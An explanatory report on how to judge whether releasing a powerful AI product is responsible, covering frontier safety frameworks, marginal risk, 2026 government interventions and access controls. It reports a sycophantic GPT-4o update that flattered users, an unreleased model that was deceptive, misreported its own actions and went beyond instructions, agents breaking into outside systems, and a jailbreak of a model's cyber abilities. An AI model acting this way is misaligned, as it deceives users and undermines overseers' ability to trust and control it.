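# Judging whether the release of a powerful AI product is responsible, and what public pressure does

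## What deployment is and what makes it responsible

Deployment is the step at which a company makes an artificial intelligence (AI) system available for real use, whether to everyone or to a chosen group of customers. Companies deploy generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or computer code on request, before anyone knows all that it will do. The same program may answer a schoolchild, a fraudster and an oncologist, and no test team can try every request that millions of people will type. Judging whether a company released its product responsibly therefore means looking at what it did before the release and how it prepared for surprises, as well as at the results.

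### Models, products and features

Companies rarely deploy a model by itself. A model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. A product includes the model, its interface, default settings, filters, terms of use and the places where people can use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications. A deployment can also be smaller than a product. For example, adding a memory or an image editor to a chatbot already on sale gives its users a new ability.

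The company that builds the model is the developer, and whoever puts it into a product is the deployer. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, but it was only the developer for a talking teddy bear that used its model.

For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report from the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys and tested the three that worked properly. One was Kumma, a $99 bear from the company FoloToy, which ran by default on OpenAI's model GPT-4o. OpenAI did not allow children under 13 to use its models directly. When the researchers asked where to find knives, the bear's reply named the kitchen drawer and the knife block and advised asking an adult. In conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour, its safeguards failed, and its replies included sexual details that the researchers had not brought up. (A safeguard is any measure that lowers the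 chance or severity of harm, such as a filter, an access limit or human review.) The other two toys, a stuffed rocket and a small robot, mostly deflected such questions, though the robot named likely places for matches when the user's age was set to five.

GPT-4o's answer to a question about where people keep their knives is harmless for an adult but hazardous when a stuffed animal gives it to a four-year-old. The toys were not a controlled experiment, since the makers of the rocket and the robot do not say clearly which models they use. The bear provides better evidence because its owner can switch models. When the researchers ran it on a model from the company Mistral, it gave step-by-step instructions for striking a match. Two models from different developers failed in the same toy, which suggests that the problem lies in the product around them. Individual features also mattered. The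 robot kept almost nothing from one prompt to the next, which may have made it less engaging but left less room for a conversation to drift.

*The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026) argues that a product may inherit a model's weakness, but the conclusion of the model's safety test does not automatically apply to the product. In one hypothetical example, a security assistant summarises its scans accurately but has skipped the most important machines, leaving the customer exposed. In another, a product's access controls can make a model's error harmless. Similarly, *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that a model that looks fair in one use may do harm in another, depending on whom it affects and what decision it informs.

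Older branches of engineering assess safety for a particular use. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) observes that safety engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speeds and weather, whereas safety work on the most capable AI models typically concerns dangers that exist apart from any one application, such as help with making bombs. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a model nobody can misuse is about as feasible as a computer nobody can misuse, according to the Berkman Klein Center's notice *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), which summarises their essay. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* replies that some measures belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, so a blanket rule either way is unhelpful. This seems right, because a model that gives usable help with a chemical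 weapon is a concern in almost any product. An open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run, also reaches its users without whatever filters the developer built around its own version.

### Harm, law and responsibility

People ask whether a release harmed anyone, whether the company broke the law, and whether it acted responsibly given what it knew or could have found out. They often ask these questions together, but the answer to one doesn't always settle the others.

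Suppose two firms use the same model to build chatbots that answer questions about medicines. The careful firm spends four months testing with pharmacists, opens the service only to adult customers of one pharmacy chain, keeps records and authorizes an on-call pharmacist to switch it off. In the sixth week, the chatbot confuses two drugs because of a misspelling that no tester had tried, and a customer ends up in hospital. The firm shuts down the service within the hour, writes to everyone who had asked about either drug and pays the customer's costs. The hasty firm launches to the public after a weekend of demonstrations, keeps no records and receives no complaints in the first three months.

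The careful firm clearly behaved better, even though its outcome looks worse. The hasty firm may have been lucky, but without records it cannot tell whether its three months were harmless. Palia and colleagues similarly argue that passing a finite set of tests is evidence that failures are absent only if the testers can justify their choice of cases and their estimate of how often real users will meet such situations.

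Outcomes still count as evidence. If a published list of easily confused drug names already contained the pair in question, the careful firm could have found the problem, and the verdict on it changes. The standard includes what a company could have found out because a standard based only on what it knew would reward it for not looking. Once a customer is in hospital, the firm knows about the confusion, so relaunching the chatbot unchanged would be much worse than the original launch.

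Whether a release is legal is a separate question from whether it is responsible. In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, Moses (2026) surveyed California's rules in November 2026 and found no substantive standard that a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) must meet before release. The state's main statute on such models, SB 53, requires their developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. A developer could meet all of those duties and still release something reckless, or miss a filing date for a product it had tested thoroughly.

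Judging a release also means deciding whose conduct to judge. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) describes how the division among developers, deployers and users can become unclear once people rely on these systems for everyday decisions. In the bear's case, OpenAI's policies put the duty to keep minors safe on the companies using its models. OpenAI told Murray and colleagues that it offered some tools for detecting harmful content and monitored for violations, but they could not establish whether toy makers had to use the tools. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) reported that OpenAI suspended FoloToy after the test results came out. Later, according to Futurism's *Model Behavior*, FoloToy was still advertising OpenAI models while OpenAI maintained that the ban stood, and PIRG could not determine how both could be true. It is fair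 to ask each company about the part it controls, which for the toy maker is the bear's filters and its testing with children in mind, and for OpenAI is whom it supplies and whether it checks on them.

### Six questions

Two voluntary documents from the years just after ChatGPT's launch provide most of what is needed to judge a developer's conduct. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) comes from Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups. A developer picks the type of model and the type of release, from fully open to internal only, and receives a list of practices, some marked as a minimum and some as going further. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the second document, the Generative AI Profile, in July 2024 as a companion to its general risk framework. The profile, titled *Artificial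 Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), describes twelve risks, from weapons information to confidently stated falsehoods, and suggests actions. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, which are developers' published rules linking what a model can do to the safeguards it needs (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

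Neither document contains the following six questions in this form. They condense what the two have in common.

1. Did the company look for likely harms before release? NIST suggests setting minimum thresholds in advance for a "go/no-go" decision. It also warned that the tests of the day might not match real conditions: a model that passes a professional exam has not thereby shown that it is reliable in the profession. Partnership on AI adds testing for unintended uses that a developer can foresee. A child talking to a teddy bear for an hour is foreseeable.

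2. Does access match the risk? Some abilities are reasonable to offer to a hospital whose identity the company has checked and unreasonable to offer to anonymous accounts. For restricted releases of frontier models, Partnership on AI lists checks on identity or eligibility and limits on how much anyone can use.

3. Can the company see misuse and failure? The minimum for those same releases is continuous monitoring, including for risks that arise when people combine the model with others. For narrow models released openly the guidance has only a lighter, optional version, such as reading public forums, because the developer no longer runs the system. NIST wants companies to record near misses as well as harms.

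4. Can it act quickly? NIST calls for a plan to halt a deployment that poses unacceptable risk and for a working means of switching the system off. Partnership on AI distinguishes restricting a model to fewer uses, suspending it during repairs and retiring it for good. With an open-weight model, the developer gives up most of this ability on the day of release, since it cannot switch off what others have built from the files.

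5. Does it repair harm and tell those affected? An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it, and the definition that NIST quotes covers psychological injury and violations of rights as well as physical damage. NIST's suggestions include a route by which users can seek redress, a search for the root cause and communication with affected communities. An apology on a company blog satisfies none of these by itself.

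6. Can outsiders check its claims? Here NIST recommends independent evaluation in proportion to the risk. Partnership on AI is more concrete about frontier models: outside researchers should get enough access, computing power and time before deployment, although it concedes that robust third-party auditing remains an open challenge. Sometimes a check is cheaper than that. PIRG's began with the purchase of a $99 bear.

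Good answers to some of these questions do not make up for bad answers to others. Excellent monitoring helps little if the company cannot act on what it sees, and a fast shutdown does not help a person already harmed. The answers can also become outdated. Partnership on AI encourages developers to renew the process when an update greatly expands what a model can do, for instance by adding video to a text system or connecting it to live databases. Documents alone are also weak proof that a release is responsible. Palia and colleagues, who propose such a record, warn that it could become "compliance theater" if companies reward staff for completing the form instead of for sound reasoning.

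### The cost of withholding

A company that holds back a useful product also leaves people worse off. If the medicines chatbot is never released, it can't warn anyone about a dangerous combination of pills. Murray and colleagues, who do not advocate AI toys, cite a study in which talking to a chatbot improved primary-school pupils' results in English as a foreign language. These losses are easy to overlook because people don't complain about a warning they never knew they could have had. Governments face a similar problem when deciding when to regulate. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of California's law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call it an evidence dilemma, because rules that come too early may entrench ineffective policies and rules that come too late may leave society exposed to serious risks.

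So "zero risk" cannot be the criterion. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad it would be, and notes that any claim of harm presumes a baseline situation that the AI made worse. Much of the debate about dangerous knowledge is therefore about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. In 2024 NIST summarised existing research as finding that chatbots gave minimal help with planning biological attacks beyond what a search engine offered. That finding applies to the models of that time, and a developer has to repeat the comparison for each stronger model.

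One weakness of the argument from benefits is that companies readily make it when they have something to sell. The people who gain from a release are often not the ones who bear its risks. Companies also usually have options between releasing everything and releasing nothing. FoloToy could have held its bear back for a month to build and test a better filter, and children would have lost very little. Patients might lose much more from a month's delay to a tool that catches medication errors.

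No test result settles such trade-offs, and Palia and colleagues reject the idea of a universal passing score. If a company goes ahead despite unresolved doubts, they want it to name the person who accepted the remaining uncertainty, record why that person found it tolerable, and state in advance what would reopen the decision.

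## How the decision to release is made

At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, accepts the remaining risk of a release. This rule is in an appendix to the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's safety framework for its most capable models. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how OpenAI plans to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. At the time, OpenAI (2026) called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach, and in August 2026 the company was still applying that framework's thresholds to new models. Together, the two frameworks describe the whole decision, from listing possible harms to final sign-off.

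### From a list of harms to a signature

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: helping with biological or chemical weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. An ability must meet five criteria to be tracked. There must be a plausible path from the ability to severe harm, and testers must be able to measure the ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. AI must make possible something earlier tools did not. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to repair. The newer framework sets a lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, and adds harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model.

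Most of what goes wrong with AI products falls below both thresholds. A teddy bear that talks about sex to a four-year-old, for example, is far below them, so other policies and tests have to catch it. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. A year later, manipulation returned in the legal framework. OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before release.

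The company then tests the model. Automated tests measure stand-ins for the dangerous ability, and for each test the company sets in advance a score at which the model may have reached a threshold. Slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts, check whether the automated tests are right. Because a real attacker would try to get around the model's refusals, the testers use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because people keep finding ways to get better performance from a model after its release.

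Every new frontier model goes through this process. A smaller update to an existing model goes through it only if the model's abilities have grown unexpectedly or its conditions of use have changed greatly.

The developer then compares the model's abilities with capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical.

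| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole production of a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or runs novel attacks when given only a goal |
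| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, or sustains progress at about five times the 2024 pace for several months |

Under its framework, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it must also have them during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

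The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reads a report on a model's capabilities and judges from all the evidence which side of a threshold the model is on, since test scores do not settle this. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a forthcoming model. The company tightened security, began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself), and paused any internal work on Astra if that work did not yet meet the stricter requirements.

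That is less than the general halt the framework prescribes at Critical, and OpenAI's announcement did not specify a Critical standard for safeguards. The company could reply that failing to rule out a level differs from reaching it, but it had written in May that it had treated models in exactly this situation as having crossed the threshold. It began a phased release of GPT-6 Astra in September.

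For a model over a threshold, the company lists the ways severe harm could occur and matches safeguards to each. For harm by malicious users, the company can argue that the model refuses harmful requests and withstands jailbreaks (tricks for getting around refusals), that monitoring would catch abusers in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For harm the model might cause on its own, the company can argue that the model reliably follows instructions, that overseers would notice and stop it, or that it lacks the permissions to do damage. OpenAI promises to set a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard. One suggested measure is how long the company takes to patch a newly discovered jailbreak.

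The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but doesn't define how much is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that without a stated level of assurance this is not much of a commitment. The objection is fair, because two careful readers could disagree about whether the same evidence was sufficient, and nothing in the text would settle the disagreement.

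The Safety Advisory Group then judges the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or a narrower release. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI commits not to deploy until further measures reduce it. If the risk is acceptable, the company writes down why, along with the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. This record is close to the one Palia and colleagues want, although OpenAI keeps the right to redact or summarize what it publishes.

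### Who can say no

The Safety Advisory Group cannot stop a launch; in the framework's words, it "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, makes all final decisions and may decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision, and the board may reverse it where necessary. The board of OpenAI Ireland also has an oversight role for models offered in the European Union.

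This arrangement makes it clear who is responsible, but it makes the same person accountable for both the company's revenue and its caution, and the people best placed to object owe their positions to that person. A board can correct this only if it hears about any disagreement before the launch and is willing to act on it.

Anthropic's counterpart is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as voluntary. The first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, relies on a roadmap of safety goals and on Risk Reports, which outside reviewers may examine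 (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. None of these powers lets it veto a launch. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework left approval to internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council. So under all three frameworks, an outside expert can supply evidence against a release but has no vote on it.

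### Marginal risk

Whether a remaining risk is acceptable depends partly on what would happen anyway. Marginal risk makes that comparison explicit:

marginal risk = probability of harm with the release − probability of harm without it

Both probabilities have to concern the same harm over the same period. Suppose the chance of a certain kind of attack is 1.0% a year without a new model, because determined people already have textbooks, search engines and older models. With the new model the chance is 1.2%, so the marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points. If such an attack would injure 5,000 people, the release adds 10 expected injuries a year to the 50 already expected. An assessment should count those 10 against the release, even though such attacks were possible before, but not the other 50.

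Now suppose that the company allows each release to add up to 0.25 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack, compared with the risk that already exists on the day of launch. Ten releases in a row that each add 0.2 points would all pass, but together they would raise the yearly chance of an attack from 1.0% to 3.0% and the expected injuries from 50 to 150. The total is the same if ten companies release one model each, though each company can then truthfully say that it added very little.

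One remedy is to measure every release against the same baseline. Against the original 1.0%, the second release in the example is an increase of 0.4 points, so it fails. OpenAI's High threshold for biology similarly compares a novice using the model with a novice using the tools of 2021, regardless of how many capable chatbots have appeared since. It compares abilities rather than probabilities because nobody knows the probabilities to a tenth of a point. With a fixed baseline, however, a company may end up guarding information that anyone can get from a competitor.

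For that reason OpenAI may relax its safeguard requirements, though not the threshold, if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable protections. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are better than none, but the last one makes the minimum level of protection depend on the least careful company in the market. A series of small relaxations could also each pass the test of not "meaningfully" increasing the risk.

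### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The frameworks help little with a fault that nobody has listed. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please people at the expense of the truth. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, gives an unusually detailed account of the decision to release the update.

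The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial on their own. One change used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a training signal. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

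Before the launch, the standard tests generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each new model, felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no test for it in the launch process.

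OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to trust the favourable numbers or a vague unease. It launched because the users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

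The A/B test worked as designed, but it measured whether people liked the answers. A sycophantic model does well on that measure, and many users demanded GPT-4o back when OpenAI withdrew it altogether that August. A larger trial of the same kind would therefore only have produced more confidence in the wrong conclusion. The testers' unease was weak evidence, but it was the only evidence from people examining the behaviour itself. It would have justified a week's delay to find out what was bothering them, since the update fixed nothing urgent and users would have lost very little by waiting.

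Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also promised to treat hallucination (confidently invented answers), deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test results are good. Until then, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, and the tests that could block a launch had focused on malicious users. Other changes included letting users who want to give feedback try updates early, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and announcing even minor updates.

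All this comes from OpenAI's own account, written under heavy criticism. OpenAI admits that its testers had sensed a problem and that it went ahead with the release anyway, and this central point is credible because it is unflattering. Outsiders had no comparable way to check how strongly the testers had objected, or to whom.

### Releasing early in order to learn

Companies often defend early release as a way to make products safer. They argue that tests before release always miss something, so a company that waits for perfect tests will learn about real use only when its models are much stronger and their mistakes more serious. In the first edition of its framework, OpenAI (2023) credited "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing successive versions and learning from each, with improving its safety work.

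The sycophancy episode supports part of this, because a laboratory test would have been unlikely to reveal how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. OpenAI said it had not fully recognized how common this use was, and that it had seen much less of it a year earlier.

The objection to testing a product by releasing it is that its faults can harm users, who may gain nothing from what the company learns. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, put the number of people using ChatGPT at 500 million a week. At that scale, a fault that seriously harms one user in a million within a week harms 500 people, none of whom volunteered for the test. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so someone in a mental health crisis that weekend had no reason to suspect that the chatbot's encouragement was a side effect of new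 training.

Each side is right about some releases. Learning from users is reasonable when the possible harm is small and reversible, when the first group is small and knows what it is trying, and when the company measures what might go wrong. The April update did not meet the last two conditions. OpenAI already had a small trial, and if it had tested for sycophancy there, it could have learned the same lesson while exposing far fewer users. The optional early trial it promised afterwards would also let users choose whether to take part.

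The argument that a company can learn from a release and then correct the harm does not work for the worst harms, because nobody can undo an epidemic. OpenAI's own framework implies this, since the company tracks an ability because the resulting harm would be immediate or irreparable.

### Governments and withdrawn releases in 2026

Until 2026, American companies largely made these decisions themselves. On 12 June that year, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The order was an export control, a legal restriction on foreign access to sensitive technology. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first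 known American use of export control powers in this way.

The immediate cause of the shutdown was therefore a legal order, not a fault that Anthropic had found itself. A report from Amazon prompted the order. According to CyberScoop, Amazon's researchers claimed to have jailbroken Fable's cybersecurity abilities, which alarmed the administration. The government's letter gave no details, so Anthropic inferred the reason. It reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique had uncovered a few minor, known flaws.

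Anthropic mainly objected that the jailbreak added almost no risk, because other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without one. On the evidence the company described, this argument is persuasive about that particular technique. It is less persuasive about the model as a whole, because a more capable model also adds risk from jailbreaks that nobody has found yet. Anthropic itself thought it likely that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of the model's abilities. It responded that thousands of hours of testing had not produced one and that it had built its monitoring to catch one quickly.

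Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, a program that sorts requests and answers into allowed and suspicious. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the classifier. The government first let a select group of organizations use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown, as Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

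Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of partners that the government had approved. Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time that the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Axios's source said the reason was that the model's cyber capability resembled that of Mythos. OpenAI agreed, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement.

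After technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives, the White House cleared the model for a public launch on 9 July. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) quotes OpenAI's complaint that such a process "keeps the best tools" from users and businesses. An executive order President Trump signed in June sets out a voluntary version of the process, in which developers can share a model with the government 30 days before release.

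The White House had begun taking part in the final decision without publishing a standard that a model had to meet. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. That seems right. A government that sees several companies' models can notice risks that no single company would. But without a published standard, companies cannot prepare for the government's test, and the public cannot tell whether officials applied it evenly.

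In the autumn, companies chose to hold back models. On 28 September, after the Wall Street Journal broke the story, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who explained that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but did not quite meet the bar for "staying within scope and authorization" or for how it told users about its work. It was also more deceptive than the previous version and sometimes misreported its own actions. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the model was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

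The reasons OpenAI gave concern the model's behaviour, not a capability threshold. After the sycophancy episode, the company had promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, as grounds for stopping a launch. In April 2025 it released a model despite its testers' doubts because users liked it, but in September 2026 it gave up a model that was better in some respects because it could not trust the model's reports. The new rule may explain the change, but so may the break-ins by OpenAI's agents into outside systems in June and July, since another such incident in a public product would have been very damaging.

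Anthropic followed on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause would last until Anthropic had improved its classifiers for catching misuse, which were not yet good enough for more capable models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei also announced a six-week delay to the company's latest model and was prepared to extend it in January. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

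Because such pauses are expensive, they are better evidence of restraint than a published policy. But the company still decides when its classifiers are good enough. Amodei proposed addressing this with new legislation that would empower a federal centre to decide when a pause is warranted.

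## Access controls

Access controls are the rules and technical limits on who can use an AI system, for which tasks and how much. A pause like Anthropic's in November keeps a model from everyone, but in most releases some people get the model before others, or get a version that will do more for them. Training a model to refuse cannot replace these controls, because a request for a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software) may come from a criminal or from a hospital's own security team, and often nothing in the request shows which.

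### From GPT-2 to structured access

Staged release means widening access in steps, with a check before each step. OpenAI made it famous in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that looks weak today. OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions. It released the others over the next nine months and said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two outside computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had built and published their own copy of the largest version, so the last months of the delay probably achieved little.

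Releasing a product in stages keeps a fault from reaching everyone at once, but it makes some people wait. It works only if the company looks for the right problem in the early group, which OpenAI did not do in its trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o. The early group also has to resemble the later ones in the ways that matter, since a trial with security engineers, for example, will not show how a chatbot treats a lonely teenager.

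Each stage of GPT-2's release was irreversible because OpenAI published the model's files. In 2022 the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane described an alternative in *Structured Access*. The developer keeps the files on its own computers, and people use the model through an interface that the developer controls. Most leading American models are now released this way. The developer can later change the rules for one customer or for all of them, and most of the controls below depend on this ability.

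### Controls on ordinary accounts

An identity check ties an account to a real person, which deters anonymous abuse and makes it harder for someone to return under a new name after a ban. It also disadvantages people who lack suitable documents or have good reasons not to give a technology company their passport. Criminals can use stolen documents, and even a genuine passport doesn't show what its holder intends to do. Requiring payment is a much weaker substitute. A card may help to trace an abuser, but a paywall mostly excludes people who don't want to pay, so xAI chose an odd remedy when it limited Grok's image editing to paying users.

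An age check that asks for a date of birth stops only children who answer truthfully. Checking a document works better, but it makes every adult prove their age and creates a store of sensitive data. Companies therefore also estimate age from how a person uses the product, as OpenAI began to do in ChatGPT in January 2026. Suppose a service has 900,000 adult users and 100,000 minors, and its estimate flags 90% of the minors and 5% of the adults as minors. The service would then restrict 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so a third of the people restricted would be adults, and 10,000 minors would keep the adult version. Catching more of those minors would mean restricting more adults too.

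Those errors matter less if a flagged user keeps the account and gets a more careful version of the product. OpenAI takes this approach, and its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model applies age-appropriate limits more consistently than its predecessor. But a check on the account holder does not protect a child who borrows a parent's phone. It would not have helped with the talking teddy bear either, because the toy's maker was OpenAI's customer and the four-year-old had no account.

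Usage limits, such as a cap on requests per hour, slow down abuse that requires many requests, like mass phishing or distillation (training a new model on a stronger model's outputs). Most users never notice a cap, but researchers and small firms with large jobs do. A cap doesn't prevent harm that takes only one answer, and people can get around it by opening more accounts. Forkast's coverage of the Chinese company Moonshot mentions Anthropic's public complaint about some 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

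Companies block whole countries because of sanctions, export controls or local laws that a product does not yet meet. The block applies to everyone there, including hospitals and security teams, but people can get around it by disguising their location or buying through a reseller. Anthropic does not sell its models in China, yet The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training its model Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If that is true, the block failed to stop the kind of user it was meant to stop. Country blocks also depend on location rather than nationality, so they could not have satisfied the June export order on foreign nationals.

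Switching off a single feature usually disrupts users less than blocking people does. For example, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, the public model Claude Fable 5.1 declines high-risk requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences or hands them to another Anthropic model, and answers everything else itself. This approach works poorly when the same ability is both useful and dangerous, since people have to find a security flaw before they can either repair or exploit it. Users can also split a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces and ask for them in separate conversations. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it had improved how its safeguards handle context across conversations.

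Default settings matter because most people never change them. A company can use this to protect users or to take something from them, as Meta did by using Instagram photos by default. A safe default prevents accidents, such as an automated job running with weaker safeguards when it didn't need to, but it will not stop anyone who wants the riskier setting.

Companies usually combine several of these controls. In May 2026, Google released Gemini Spark, an agent that works on a user's behalf around the clock, to trusted testers and to Ultra plan subscribers in the United States who were at least 18, according to Google's *Release notes*. A staged release with a paywall, an age limit and a country limit is a reasonable way to start with a product that can act in someone's name, though the paywall has more to do with Google's pricing than with safety.

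### Trusted access: how Daybreak works

Trusted access means giving a capability only to users whose identity and purpose the company has checked. OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity is called Daybreak, and OpenAI explains in detail how to apply on its help pages.

An individual applicant must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. The applicant must first secure the account with at least two sign-in methods. One must be a hardware key, a small device that the owner plugs in or taps to log in. The account then stops accepting passwords and codes sent by email or text message. Anyone who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account for good.

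The company Persona next carries out an identity check. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, this check connects a real person to the account when OpenAI decides whether to trust them, while the key makes it much harder for a thief to take over the account afterwards. Existing members who did not adopt a key would fall back to ordinary access, according to FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*.

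OpenAI then decides whether to approve the applicant, based on their identity, the intended work, the risks, and how much they could strengthen security more widely. Neither passing the checks nor signing a commercial contract guarantees approval.

Approved users may work only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell their access or build it into a product for customers, and they must agree to a policy against cyber abuse. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* also lists legal attestations and monitoring among the conditions. An attestation is only a promise and will not deter a committed criminal, but it removes the excuse of a misunderstanding and gives OpenAI clear grounds for ending someone's access. Attestation is probably the weakest step because OpenAI cannot easily confirm that a server's owner has agreed to a test,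 so monitoring has to make up for some of that weakness.

Even after approval, nothing changes until the user turns Daybreak on. OpenAI has made this default stricter. Programs that connected to its earlier models automatically received the highest level of access their owner had. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, they get the ordinary safeguards unless the request specifies otherwise.

Daybreak has two levels. Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, studying malicious software and checking repairs. Red also covers authorized attacks, such as penetration tests, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems. Individuals can apply only for Blue. Organizations need separate approval for Red and a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist model they can reach only from approved network addresses.

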